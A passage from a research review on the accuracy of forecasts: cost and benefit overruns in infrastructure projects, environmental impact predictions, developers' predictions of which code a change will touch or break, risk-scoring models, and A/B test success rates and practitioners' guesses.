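| Buildings | 1.36 | 0.99 | 20 |
| Bridges | 1.32 | 0.96 | 26 |
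| Roads | 1.24 | 0.96 | 532 |

(The paper's text gives the dams' average overrun as 85%, not the 96% in its table.)

On average, planners underestimated costs and overestimated benefits for every type of project, but the size of the benefit errors varied widely by type. The benefits of roads, bridges and buildings came within 4% of forecasts on average, while railways attracted a third fewer passengers than planned. Individual forecasts can be far off even when the average error is small, because a road with half the expected traffic and one with 50% more would average out to no error.

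The Channel Tunnel between Britain and France shows how underestimated costs and overestimated demand combine. When its owner, Eurotunnel, raised money from the public in 1987, it suggested in the prospectus that 10% would be a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. The actual cost was about twice the forecast. More than five years after the tunnel opened, passenger numbers were 45% of the forecast for its first year, and rail freight was 40%. Traffic had still not caught up with the forecasts after 20 years. Suppose planners had expected £2 of benefits for every £1 spent, with benefits proportional to the number of passengers. With 45% of the passengers and twice the cost, the tunnel would have returned 2 × 0.45 ÷ 2 = 0.45, or 45p for every £1 spent.

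Sometimes a project's extra benefits make up for its cost overrun. The light railway between Karlsruhe and Bretten in Germany cost 78% more than forecast, but its benefits were 158% higher than forecast, so its benefit-cost ratio was 1.45 times the forecast (2.58 ÷ 1.78). But Flyvbjerg and Bester found that in about 80% of projects, extra benefits did not make up for extra costs.

They also conclude that a typical assessment overestimates the ratio of benefits to costs by 50–200%, depending on the type of project. That seems too high for roads. Dividing the average cost error by the average benefit error gives an overestimate of about 29% for roads and 112% for railways. This is only a rough check because the two averages come from partly different projects.

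These benefit figures measure how well planners predicted a project's use, not its effect. A new railway could carry exactly as many passengers as planners expected but hardly reduce car traffic, if most of them used to take the bus. Estimating the effect on car traffic would require working out how much there would have been without the railway, which passenger counts do not show.

### Honest error or deliberate understatement?

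*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002), an earlier study of cost forecasts alone, examined 258 transport projects worth $90 billion. Planners had underestimated the cost of 86% of them, and actual costs were on average 28% higher than forecast. The researchers concluded that lying best explained the underestimates.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues doubted that honest mistakes explained why planners usually underestimated costs. Planners making honest mistakes should overestimate about as often as they underestimate, and they should improve with practice, but the errors were about as large at the end of a 70-year period as at the beginning. The researchers thought it implausible that a whole profession could remain over-optimistic for decades without noticing, though over-optimism might explain a beginner's low estimates. Promoters have a lasting reason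 to underestimate, because low figures help to get projects approved and forecasters are rarely punished for being wrong.

The most direct evidence of lying came from the planning scholar Martin Wachs, who interviewed officials, consultants and planners who had worked on American public transport projects. Planners, engineers and economists told him they had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One had repeatedly lowered a project's cost figures and raised its passenger figures to please a local politician. But Wachs studied only a few projects and acknowledged that most of the evidence was circumstantial. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also wrote that they had not conclusively proved that lying was the main cause.

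The first step of their argument is weaker than it looks because the selection effect described earlier can make honest forecasters look too optimistic. Harrington and colleagues discuss a version of this effect called the winner's curse. Suppose a ministry is choosing between two bridge designs. Each would really cost £100 million, and honest engineers are equally likely to estimate £80 million or £120 million for each. The ministry picks the design with the lower estimate. Three times out of four, at least one estimate will be £80 million, so the chosen bridge will run 25% over budget. With three designs, 88% of bridges would go over budget, and the average overrun across all bridges would be about 20%. These figures are close to those for real transport projects, even though nobody in the example lied or was optimistic.

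The example doesn't show that this happened, and larger overruns like those on railways would need larger errors or more options. It also doesn't explain why the problem lasted 70 years. A ministry that knew its chosen estimates were usually too low could add a margin. Some governments now do this with reference class forecasting, which adjusts an estimate using the results of similar past projects. Leaving a well-known error uncorrected for decades is better evidence of bad incentives than the error itself.

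Flyvbjerg's 2002 study rejected optimism as a primary cause, but Flyvbjerg and Bester later treated it as a central one, alongside deliberate misrepresentation. They also acknowledged that selection could produce the same pattern.

Some promoters did lie. Executives who misled investors about the cost and completion date of two nuclear reactors in South Carolina pleaded guilty to fraud. But we can't tell from a few convictions or the interviews how much of the average overrun is due to deceit.

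### Objections to the infrastructure samples

Two construction researchers, Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, disputed these conclusions in 2018. TransportXtra's *Academics clash over causes of transport project cost rises* quotes them saying that "no evidence at all" supports delusion and deception as the main explanations. In *On de-bunking 'fake news' in a post truth era*, Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) added that the data behind the optimism explanation rested on "methodological artifacts". Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) replied to the 2018 criticism point by point in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*.

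Part of the dispute is about which forecast to score. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui preferred the budget at the time the builder signs the contract, which is later and usually more accurate. The choice can make a large difference, as with the Suez Canal, which cost 20 times its earliest estimate but three times the estimate made the year before construction began. The contract budget is the right one for judging a builder. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answered that they wanted to know whether politicians had good information when they approved a project, and a later budget could not have informed that decision.

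Harrington's audit followed the same principle by scoring the EPA's 1986 assessment of a ban on ozone-destroying chemicals instead of the 1988 revision. The 1986 version generally overestimated the costs and the revision was more accurate, but the 1986 version had more influence on the American decision to sign the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased the chemicals out.

The critics also objected that the 258 projects were not representative of all transport projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues agreed, and noted that the original study had said so. They argued that the true overruns are probably larger, because well-run projects keep better records and managers of failed ones have reason to withhold theirs. This is plausible, but they did not measure overruns in the missing projects. The sample could instead overstate overruns if spectacular failures attract public inquiries that publish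 the figures.

They replied to the charge of cherry-picking by saying that they had included every project with valid and reliable data, and that the critics had shown no violation of this rule. Outsiders cannot easily check this because many sources released their figures only under non-disclosure agreements.

Other samples support the direction of the finding, though not its exact size. In a study of 58 Australian transport projects that Love himself co-wrote, 95% exceeded their budgets, even when overruns were measured from the contract. The critics cited the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, which had found that most projects came in close to their announced costs. But the institute had no early cost data for 68% of its projects and assumed that none of those had an early overrun. Among the 51 projects for which it collected the figures by hand, 65% went over budget, and the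 average overrun was 52%. The objections therefore weaken the explanation for overruns and the precise averages more than the finding that planners usually underestimate costs.

### Predictions that nobody can check

Many governments require an environmental impact statement before they approve a large development. The statement predicts effects such as noise, water pollution and harm to wildlife, so it covers downstream effects more directly than a construction budget does.

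Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000) used site visits, interviews and documents to try to check 865 predictions from 28 British projects that had received planning permission. They could check only 488 (56%). Of those, 383 (79%) were accurate or nearly accurate and 105 were inaccurate.

The 79% covers only the predictions that the auditors could check, so it does not measure the accuracy of environmental statements in general. The auditors confirmed 383 of the 865 predictions, or 44%. The true accuracy would be 44% if all the predictions they could not check were wrong, and 88% if all of them were right. It could be anywhere in between, because the predictions that auditors can check may be easier or harder to get right than the others.

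A prediction can be checked only if it is specific. An auditor with a sound meter can test a forecast that traffic noise at the nearest house will stay below 55 decibels, but no measurement could settle whether a new road will cause "some disturbance to birds". Even a precise prediction can't be checked if nobody measured the noise or counted the birds before construction began.

An Australian audit had less favourable results. R. C. Buckley reviewed 181 environmental impact statements in 1991 and found the predictions less than 50% accurate, according to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's assessing the assessments*. Buckley's percentage measures how close the predicted and actual impacts were on average, while the British one is the share of predictions that auditors judged to be about right, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. The same article quotes the ecologist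 Joanne Treweek's complaint that a lack of monitoring has greatly hampered the development of better methods.

*Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, a page from EIANZ, a professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, says that only a handful of studies have tried to verify the predictions in impact assessments, even though governments use them to decide whether developments go ahead.

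The other audits have the same problem. Harrington and colleagues could not determine whether the total cost estimate was accurate for six of their 25 rules. Some experts were confident that evidence existed for other rules, but the researchers could not find it. Regulators had no legal duty and little incentive to check afterwards, and an unfavourable result might embarrass them. Flyvbjerg and Bester rejected about a quarter of the cost data they found and half of the benefit data, often because it was unclear which year or price level the figures referred to. In all these fields, researchers know less about whether changes worked than about what they cost.

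### Why the errors differ in direction

The audits do not support a general rule that official assessments are too rosy or too gloomy.

| | Costs | Effects or benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Regulations | Usually too high | Too high about twice as often as too low |
| Charges for driving (two cases) | Too high | Too low |
| Infrastructure | Too low for every type of project | Too high for rail; close on average for roads |
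| Household energy-saving programme | Not covered | Too high at nearly all later sites |

The last row of the table is Allcott's study, described earlier. Its predictions came from trial data, not from a promoter who might inflate them, so deception can't explain every overestimate of benefits. The table leaves out the environmental audits because their figures show how close predictions were to outcomes, not whether they were too high or too low.

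Harrington and colleagues suggest one reason why cost errors differ between public projects and regulations. A public agency and its contractors both want a project to go ahead, and neither gains from drawing attention to rising costs. A regulator faces firms that usually oppose the rule and will complain loudly if it underestimates their costs. Harrington and colleagues admit that this doesn't explain why new technology, which so often makes regulations cheaper than expected, does not seem to do the same for dams and railways.

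How to correct an official forecast depends on the kind of change it covers. Raising the cost estimate by a third would make the typical railway assessment more accurate but the typical estimate of a regulation's total cost less accurate.

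## How well do developers predict what a code change will touch or break?

Forecasts about software should be easier to check than forecasts about laws or railways, because version control systems record every edit to a project's files. Even so, direct tests of developers' predictions are few, small and mostly old. Researchers have put much more work into statistical models that predict which changes will cause trouble.

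### Predicting which files will change

Change impact analysis is developers' term for finding which parts of a system a proposed change will affect. Suppose an online shop that sells only in pounds wants to accept euros too.

1. The developer lists the files that the new requirement obviously involves, which are the price list and the checkout page.
2. The developer looks for other files that depend on those two, and adds the invoice and the confirmation email. The prediction is now four files.
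3. When the work is finished, the developer compares the prediction with the version history. Eight files have edits: the price list, the checkout page, the invoice, refunds, discount codes, sales reports, the tax calculation and the database layout. The email needed no edit.

Three of the four predicted files changed, so precision is 75%. The prediction covered three of the eight files that changed, so recall is 38%.

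A developer can predict every edit correctly and still break something, because a file they should have edited but forgot is on neither list. If the shop's fraud check still treats 500 euros as 500 pounds, the comparison won't reveal the mistake, and it will turn up later as a fault.

Software tools can help with the second step by following the links between files, but they tend to flag too much. *Impact Analysis*, by Jönsson and Lindvall, gives an example with six connected items in which every item affects every other if the links are followed far enough. Someone still has to judge which links matter. The first step depends mainly on human expertise, and Jönsson and Lindvall note that it is difficult to automate.

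### The Ericsson study

Lindvall and Sandahl (1998), in *How Well Do Experienced Software Developers Predict Software Change*, followed one project at the Swedish telecoms company Ericsson for four years and studied predictions for two of its releases. Before design began, the project's developers predicted which classes (self-contained units of code) they would have to change to meet the new requirements. They made these predictions as part of their normal work, and the project used them to estimate costs and decide which requirements to implement.

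Jönsson and Lindvall give the results for a system of 136 classes.

| | Changed | Did not change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted to change | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Not predicted to change | 64 | 42 | 106 |
| Total | 94 | 42 | 136 |

The developers named 30 classes, all of which changed, but these were only 32% of the classes that changed. They were right about 72 of the 136 classes, or 53%. Predicting that every class would change would have been right for 69%, though useless for planning. The developers knew something about the system, since 30 classes picked at random would have included only about 21 that changed.

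The perfect precision slightly overstates how well developers predicted changes. They often predicted that a class would change because of one requirement when it actually changed because of another, and the table counts that as a correct prediction.

For individual requirements, the number of classes that changed was between one and seven times the number predicted, so managers could not have corrected the predictions by multiplying them all by three. Some requirements that looked small turned out to be large, and vice versa, so the project may have chosen some of the wrong requirements.

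Lindvall and Sandahl also found that the developers did not know what they were good and bad at predicting, so asking them which predictions to trust would probably not have helped much.

One remedy, which Jönsson and Lindvall recommend, is to ask for a worst-case prediction alongside the usual optimistic one. They warn, however, that developers often can't believe the worst case because it covers so much of the system. At Ericsson, 94 of 136 classes changed, and a forecast of that many might have seemed absurd.

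This was a single project in the 1990s, and its developers predicted from requirements rather than from a finished code change. A reviewer who can see the proposed code has an easier task.

### How much programmers disagree

Developers most often find out what a change will affect by asking a knowledgeable colleague, according to research that Jönsson and Lindvall describe. The answer may depend heavily on which colleague they ask.

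In *A comparison of programmers' opinions in change impact analysis*, Tóth (2010) gave 11 programmers the same unfamiliar Java program, which had only 30 classes. Five were doctoral students, four were other students, and two were professional developers. Tóth picked seven methods (named blocks of code within a class) and asked what a change to each might affect. Each programmer found between 6 and 39 dependencies.

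Five algorithms varied just as widely, finding between 4 and 62 dependencies. The one that found 62 linked a piece of code to anything that could run after it. On average, it found 73% of the dependencies that a programmer had found, while a programmer found 22% of the algorithm's. Together, the programmers and algorithms identified 118 dependencies.

Tóth then showed the programmers the combined list and asked them to judge each item. Most accepted more dependencies than they had found by themselves, partly because Tóth now counted a hesitant yes as a yes. One programmer identified 36 dependencies both times, but about a third were different. Programmers may approve items on somebody else's list that they would not have listed themselves.

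Nobody made any of the seven changes, so the experiment measures how much the programmers agreed with each other, not how accurate they were. The programmer who found 39 dependencies may have been the most thorough or the most mistaken. A companion paper by Tóth, Hegedűs and colleagues, *Comparison of Different Impact Analysis Methods and Programmer’s Opinion*, looked at which algorithms came closest to the programmers' views. The programmers disagreed so much that a different algorithm might have come closest to the views of a different group.

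Written explanations of why a system's designers made their decisions may help people predict a change's impact. *Is a Design Rationale Vital When Predicting Change Impact?* (Bratthall, Johansson and Regnell, 2000) tested this in an experiment. Jönsson and Lindvall report that such explanations seemed to make the analysis faster and better in some cases.

Some companies require engineers to write their predictions down. For *Software Engineers’ Information Seeking Behavior in Change Impact Analysis*, Borg, Alégroth and Runeson (2017) interviewed 14 engineers at a company that makes safety-critical industrial control systems. Before committing any change, developers there fill in a form with 12 questions, including which documents and user manuals will need revising and which tests to run. Unlike the forecasters in the policy trials, these engineers have to identify the affected items themselves,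 though the form lists the categories.

The engineers searched databases, asked colleagues or followed recorded links between requirements, code and tests, though some did not find the links particularly useful. The interviews do not show how accurate the completed forms were.

### How often changes introduce defects

A developer who knows which files a change will touch still has to judge whether it will work. Yu, Cogo and colleagues (2024) report in *Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness* that 21% of 57,784 changes to Qt, an open-source toolkit for building applications, introduced defects. In Apache Commons Lang, an open-source library of small Java utilities, 9% of 6,839 changes did.

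Research on four operating systems, including Linux, found that 15–24% of bug fixes were incorrect and affected users (cited in Shihab, Hassan and colleagues, 2012, *An Industrial Study on the Risk of Software Changes*).

These rates are rough because researchers usually have to infer which change caused a defect. A common algorithm takes the lines that a bug fix altered and attributes the defect to the last change made to them, even if that change was harmless. When Yu and colleagues removed doubtful cases from the Apache data, the rate fell from 9% to 5%.

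Misirli, Shihab and Kamei (2015), in *Studying high impact fix-inducing changes*, give an example that shows how hard it is to identify which change introduced a bug. In 2001, a programmer working on the Perl language renamed a variable. They count this as introducing a serious bug because a 2006 change that they treat as the fix altered 329 lines in eight files. But the programmer who made that later change described it as moving related variables into a single structure, which sounds more like reorganization than repair.

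Developers presumably thought that most of these changes were good enough to include, so a defect rate measures how often that judgement was wrong, but not how many bad changes they stopped. Suppose two teams each consider 1,000 changes and release 900, of which 45 are defective, giving both teams a defect rate of 5%. If 95 of the first team's 100 rejected changes were defective, it caught 95 of 140 bad changes, or 68%. If only 5 of the second team's rejected changes were defective, it caught 5 of 50, or 10%.

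A low failure rate may also result more from testing than from developers' foresight. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a large, anonymous technology company whose engineers submit tens of thousands of changes a day. Each change goes through automated tests, review by colleagues and a small-scale trial release. Only a small fraction of changes cause severe incidents, but that rate reflects these checks as well as the engineers' ability to predict problems.

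### Developers' own risk ratings

Measuring developers' foresight requires recording their expectations before the outcome is known. Shihab and colleagues did this at a large company for a year, starting in December 2009. Developers could mark each change they submitted as risky, meaning that it needed extra review or testing, or as not risky. More than 450 developers rated over 7,000 changes.

Of the changes that developers had marked as not risky, 3.1% later introduced a bug. Shihab and colleagues call this a high level of accuracy, but the figure is hard to interpret because the company did not let them publish the overall bug rate. The ratings were very informative if 15% of all changes introduced bugs, but they contained no information if the overall rate was also 3.1%.

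The researchers did not check the "risky" ratings against later bugs, because those changes received extra scrutiny. If a developer correctly flagged a dangerous change, someone might have fixed it before release, and the warning would have looked like a false alarm. The same problem affects any attempt to score warnings that people act on.

Most of the mistakes involved changes that had related changes, such as one that relied on code a colleague had recently modified. These made up 71% of the changes that developers wrongly marked as not risky, but only 7% of those they correctly marked that way. Out of every 1,000 changes marked as not risky, about 94 had related changes, and about 22 of those introduced a bug. Of the other 906, about 9 introduced a bug.

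| Changes marked as not risky (per 1,000) | Introduced a bug | Total | Bug rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With related changes | 22 | 94 | 23% |
| Without related changes | 9 | 906 | 1% |

When developers said a change was safe, they were almost always right if it was self-contained, but wrong nearly a quarter of the time if it was connected to other work. They knew about these connections, having recorded them when submitting the change, but seem to have underestimated the danger. This weakness is particularly important for predicting downstream effects, which reach beyond the edited code.

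Developers rated the risk of only about 40% of the changes they submitted, and they may have skipped the ones they were unsure about. Developers and teams also had different ideas of what made a change risky. Shihab and colleagues built models that found about two-thirds of the changes developers had marked as risky, but these models predicted the developers' opinions, not whether the changes would cause bugs.

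In a controlled experiment, Yu and colleagues asked participants to rank three code changes by risk, then compared each ranking with the known defects per line. The 22 participants who worked without help put an average of 53% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They then reviewed the code and found 12% of the known defects.

Another 26 participants could see the author's experience and the past bugs in the files and methods involved. They ranked 77% of pairs correctly and found 30% of the defects.

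The unaided group's poor result probably understates what developers can do with code they know well. The participants did not know the project, and the researchers chose small changes so that reviewers could not simply pick out the biggest one. The experiment also used only seven changes, so the measured benefit of the extra information depends on how well it happened to fit those seven. Yu and colleagues excluded participants who hadn't completed the reviews properly, which left 48 of the 90 who finished.

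Familiarity with a particular system may matter more than general experience. Jørgensen and Sjøberg studied 54 software maintainers at a Norwegian company. Those with more experience of the specific application ran into major unexpected problems less often. Beyond a medium level, more years of general maintenance experience didn't reduce these problems further. The most experienced maintainers were no better than the others at predicting problems, and a one-variable model gave better predictions than the maintainers did.

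All these tests used code from before AI agents were writing much software, so they can't show whether the effects of an AI-written change are easier or harder for developers to predict.

### Models that rate the risk of a change

Large companies now use models to decide which changes need more attention. Meta used to ban most releases during busy periods such as Black Friday. It then asked experts to choose the parts of the code that were too risky to touch. Abreu, Murali and colleagues explain in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024) that these lists needed constant updating and were too crude. The lists would block a programmer who only edited a comment in a listed file, although comments don't affect how a program runs.

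Meta replaced the lists with a regression model, a statistical formula that calculates a risk score for each change from about a dozen facts, such as the number of files it modifies and the author's experience with them. The company holds back the changes with the highest scores. A developer whose change is held back can wait, reduce the risk or ask a manager for an exception.

Abreu and colleagues used past data to check how many severe incidents this would have prevented. They also tested a language model they had trained on Meta's past changes and then fine-tuned on examples that had or had not caused incidents.

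| Share of changes held back | Incidents caught by random choice | By the regression model | By the fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 19% | 26% |
| 10% | 10% | 28% | 42% |
| 50% | 50% | 85% | 89% |

The language model's advantage came from the fine-tuning. Without it, the same model caught fewer incidents than the regression at all three levels. General knowledge of code was apparently less useful than a record of which changes had caused incidents at Meta.

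Even the best model would have missed nearly three-quarters of the incidents when holding back 5% of changes. If severe incidents are rare, most of the changes it held back would also have been harmless. For example, if one change in 1,000 causes an incident, the model would hold back 500 of every 10,000 changes and catch two or three of the 10 dangerous ones. That may be worthwhile if holding back a change means only an extra look or a few days' delay, but a high score doesn't mean the change is likely to fail. The figures also don't show whether the models are better than Meta's engineers, because they compare the models only with one another and with chance.

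Amazon has reported better results on a different test. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, 2026) describes a system for Prime Video that uses language models to extract information about each change, such as its type and whether it breaks coding-style rules. Across Prime Video's data and a public dataset, the best model found an average of 83% of risky changes. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.81, so its precision (the share of flagged changes that were risky) must have been roughly 80%.

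Yu and colleagues got much worse results from an established defect-prediction model. On the Qt data, it found only 17% of the defective changes, and about half of its warnings were wrong. The two results are not directly comparable, because precision depends on how common risky changes are in the data. A model that is precise when a third of the changes are risky could produce mostly false alarms when only one in 1,000 is.

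The findings also differ on which warning signs matter. Kurup found that the number of lines added or deleted was an unreliable guide and that code complexity was a much better one. But the number of lines added was among the best predictors of serious defects in the six open-source projects Misirli and colleagues examined, and of which changes the developers in Shihab's study would call risky. Worrying mainly about large edits may therefore be a good rule for reviewers in one codebase and a poor one in another.

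## How often do software changes have the intended effect on users?

A software change can run without errors and still not have the effect on users that the team hoped for. An online shop might add customer reviews to its product pages without causing any bugs and sell no more than before. Companies with large websites check for this with A/B tests, and most of the ideas they test don't improve the metric they were meant to improve. These success rates alone can't show that teams are bad at predicting what users will do, though many people in the industry draw that conclusion.

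### How an A/B test checks a prediction

Suppose the shop's team expects the reviews to increase the share of visitors who buy something. The software assigns each visitor at random to the old page (A) or the new one (B), and shows them the same version whenever they return. With 100,000 visitors in each group, 5,000 buy something from the old page and 5,200 from the new one. The purchase rate is 5.0% for the old page and 5.2% for the new one, a relative increase, or "lift", of 4%.

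The team then calculates the p-value, the probability that a gap at least this large would occur by chance if the reviews had no effect. Here it is about 4%, below the usual threshold of 5%, so the team would call the result statistically significant. With a tenth as many visitors, the same purchase rates would give a p-value of about 52%, and the team would have learned very little.

### Published success rates

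About a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the metric they were designed to improve, according to *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012). *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) adds that another third had no clear effect and the rest made things worse. It puts the success rate at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, at 10–20%. *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing* (Kohavi, 2013) attributes the lower rate to Bing already being thoroughly optimized, which leaves fewer easy improvements. Ron Kohavi, who led experimentation at Microsoft, helped write most of the papers that people cite on this subject.

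*A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) lists several figures for other companies, but some of them don't count successful tests. The Google figure comes from a book by Jim Manzi, which reports that about 10% of Google's roughly 12,000 experiments in 2009 led to business changes. This isn't quite a success rate, because a company may decide against a change that tested well. The 20% credited to the web analytics writer Avinash Kaushik comes from a remark that people are wrong about what customers want 80% of the time.

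| Where | Share of tests that succeeded | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft as a whole | About 33% | First-hand, from the team that ran the tests |
| Slack, tests aimed at revenue | About 30% | Second-hand, a Slack director's tweet quoted in a textbook |
| Bing | 10–20% | First-hand |
| Customers of Optimizely, a testing software company | About 12% | First-hand, the company's 2023 benchmark |
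| Google | About 10% | Second-hand, counts business changes |
| Netflix | About 10% | Second-hand, a book saying that Netflix considers 90% of what it tries to be wrong |
| Booking.com | About 10% | Second-hand, from a book |
| Airbnb search | 8% | First-hand, with Airbnb's permission |

The rate is much higher in some collections of past tests. *Squoosh Bench* (2026), a company's evaluation of its own prediction software, uses 318 website tests that ran for more than three weeks. The new version won 137 of them, or 43%.

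### The Bing headline test

In 2012, a Bing employee suggested making ad headlines longer by adding the first line of the ad's text to the title. Managers had hundreds of proposals and gave this one a low priority. Nobody worked on it for more than six months, until an engineer noticed that building it and setting up a test would take only a few days.

Within hours, the change triggered an automatic alert for unusually high revenue, which usually means a bug such as double billing. But the 12% increase was real, and it was worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone. Bing's measures of user experience showed no significant harm. Bing repeated the test several times. According to Kohavi and Thomke, the change was the best idea for raising revenue in Bing's history.

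Bing also overestimated the effect of a change. It spent more than $25 million on showing Facebook and Twitter content beside its search results, but engagement and revenue barely rose.

These cases are better evidence of misjudgement than a low success rate is, because the company's decisions show roughly what it expected. But they are extreme examples from a company that runs more than 10,000 experiments a year. Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) write in *Introduction and Motivation* that a simple change produces a gain as large as the one from the headline change only once every few years. The cases therefore can't show how often managers misjudge an ordinary idea.

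### Does a low success rate mean bad forecasting?

Kohavi and colleagues (2012) cite these success rates as evidence of "how poor we are at assessing the values of our ideas". The reasoning is that teams build features they believe will be useful, so each feature that doesn't help is a failed prediction.

A team can expect an idea to fail and still be right to test it. Optimizely quotes a 2016 letter in which Jeff Bezos told Amazon's shareholders to take any bet with a 10% chance of a hundredfold payoff. Such bets lose nine times out of ten but return an average of $10 for every $1 staked. A team that tested only ideas like these would succeed 10% of the time, even if it forecast their chances accurately.

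Some tests are meant to make the product worse. Bing deliberately slowed down its pages to measure how much speed affects revenue, and found that each 100 milliseconds changed it by 0.6%. That test would count as a failure in a simple tally of wins, even though the engineers knew that users prefer faster pages.

To tell bad forecasts from deliberate long shots, a company would need to record each idea's estimated chance of success before testing it. The three invented teams below each test 100 ideas, of which 10 succeed.

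| Team | Stated chance of success | What happened | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% for every idea | 10 of 100 succeeded | 0.58 |
| B | 10% for every idea | 10 of 100 succeeded | 0.09 |
| C | 40% for 20 ideas, 2.5% for the other 80 | 8 of the 20 and 2 of the 80 succeeded | 0.07 |

All three teams have the same success rate. Team A is very overconfident. Team B is well calibrated but can't tell which of its proposals are good. Team C has some idea which are good, and could have found eight of the ten winners with only 20 tests.

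The company would also have to write down which metric each team expected to change and by how much. And it would have to test some of the ideas that everyone rated poorly, or it would never discover mistakes like the one about Bing's headlines.

About as many of the changes Microsoft tested did harm as did good, which is a stronger hint of poor forecasting. If the teams expected every change to help, then when a change had a clear effect, they were right about its direction only about half the time. This isn't conclusive, because a team may test a bold redesign knowing that it could easily backfire.

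Success rates also depend on what a company rewards. Kessler (2026), in *Rewarding Noise*, models a company that credits teams with the measured gains from the changes they launch. Teams then do well by running many small, imprecise tests of safe ideas, since a few will show a large gain by luck. The remedy is to shrink each measured gain towards the average true effect, and to shrink it more when the test is imprecise:

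credited gain = μ + [σ² / (σ² + τ²)] × (measured gain − μ)

Here μ is the average true effect, σ is the standard deviation of true effects and τ is the test's standard error. If μ is zero, σ is 1 percentage point and the measured gain is 3 points, the estimated true gain is 0.6 points in an imprecise test (τ = 2) and 2.4 points in a precise one (τ = 0.5).

In 2024, the managers of one heavily used part of Amazon's service adopted this rule. Compared with the same months a year earlier, teams ran about 15% fewer tests, but the tests were more precise and the ideas' true effects varied more. Launches fell by more than half, so the share of tests that led to a launch fell by at least 40%. Yet Kessler estimates that testing became about 60% more valuable. The managers changed the launch criteria at the same time, so the new scoring rule may not explain all of these changes. The share of tests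 that led to a launch fell without any sign that people had become worse at predicting.

### Guesses about which version won

The largest direct test of prediction is GoodUI's *Beyond Opinions About Opinions*, which analyses 70,149 guesses from GuessTheTest, a website where companies share A/B tests and visitors guess which version did better. GoodUI is a practitioner site that sells test data and design services, and it acknowledges that this gives it an interest in the answer.

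About 59% of the guesses were right, which suggests that someone checking a prediction made by another person or an AI system could often misjudge it. Accuracy on individual tests ranged from about 13% to 94%. On the hardest test, nearly nine in ten people chose the losing version, so asking more people would not have helped.

GoodUI takes the 59% as a sign of skill because random guessing would score 50%. But 50% is too low a baseline if new versions win most of the tests that companies choose to share. In the agency's test library studied in *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026), the new version won 257 of the 337 tests with a declared winner, so always picking the new version would have scored 76%. The GuessTheTest examples were also mostly changes to design and wording, and some were already well known in the industry.

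Dooskin removed this advantage by choosing 50 tests with significant results, half of them won by the old version. Fifteen practitioners, each with at least two years' experience of A/B testing, picked the winner 48.5% of the time. They did no better when they felt confident, and a majority vote got 24 of the 50 right. They agreed with one another far more than with the results. Dooskin estimated that their 15 opinions contained about as much information as two independent ones.

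Dooskin works for Squoosh, which sells AI predictions of A/B tests and so benefits if human experts look unreliable. Fifty tests is also a small sample, so the true accuracy could be up to about 58% within the margin of error, almost the GuessTheTest figure.

People's accuracy in guessing A/B test results varies a lot with the choice of tests. Students in a course taught by Kohavi guessed whether A would win, B would win or there would be no clear difference. About 48% of their roughly 700 guesses were right, compared with 33% expected by chance. Kohavi had picked tests with interesting lessons, including some with big effects and some that people found hard to guess. In another of Kohavi's exercises, which Dooskin reports second-hand, more than 200 practitioners averaged 2.3 right out of eight, or 29%.

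Guessing the size of an effect is harder still. For its *Experiment Estimation Study*, GoodUI picked 13 completed tests from its archive and collected 1,391 guesses about their effects from more than 100 professionals. The median guess missed by 2.7 percentage points, which was more than most of the actual effects. People got the direction right about 64% of the time, but 10 of the 13 effects were positive, so predicting an increase every time would have been right 77% of the time.

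The typical guess was 0.7 points too high overall and 3.5 points too high for changes that had done harm. More years of experience made little difference. People who had seen a similar test before missed by 2.5 points, compared with 3.2 for those who hadn't. When GoodUI combined five people's guesses, the error fell from 2.8 points to 2.3. Adding more people didn't reduce it further, and combining guesses didn't change the bias towards optimism, however many were combined.

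### When the measured result is wrong

The results used to score these guesses may themselves be wrong. GuessTheTest reported that a new page in one test had raised the conversion rate (the share of visitors who do what the site wants, such as signing up) by 337%. Only 157 people took part. Three of the 82 who saw the old page converted, compared with 12 of the 75 who saw the new one. Kohavi and colleagues calculated in 2022 that the result was more likely than not to be a false positive, a statistically significant result for a change that has no effect.

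Many people assume that a p-value below 5% leaves less than a 5% chance of a false positive. In fact the risk also depends on how many of the tested ideas work. If *s* is that share, the risk for a significant improvement is

0.025 × (1 − s) / [0.025 × (1 − s) + power × s]

Power is the probability that a test will detect a real effect of the size the team is looking for, and 80% is the usual target. The formula uses 0.025 instead of 0.05 because only half of false positives look like improvements. For 1,000 ideas, the calculation is as follows.

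| | A third of ideas work | A tenth of ideas work |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas that work | 333 | 100 |
| Significant gains among them | 267 | 80 |
| Ideas with no effect | 667 | 900 |
| Significant gains among them, by chance | 17 | 23 |
| Share of significant gains that are false | 5.9% | 22% |

At Microsoft's overall success rate, about one in 17 statistically significant gains would be false. At the 10% success rate reported for several other companies, more than one in five would be. If the tests had only 20% power, these risks would rise to 20% and 53%, respectively.

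These figures are rough. The formula assumes that failed ideas have no effect, but some do harm, and a harmful change is less likely to look good by luck, which lowers the risk. The risk is higher for teams that try several versions of an idea until one wins.

#### The rounded-button replication

In 2023, Biswas, Abell and Chacko reported in the *Journal of Consumer Research* that rounding the corners of square buttons had increased clicks by 55%. In their A/B test, about 32 of the 445 visits with square buttons led to a click, compared with 53 of the 474 with rounded ones.

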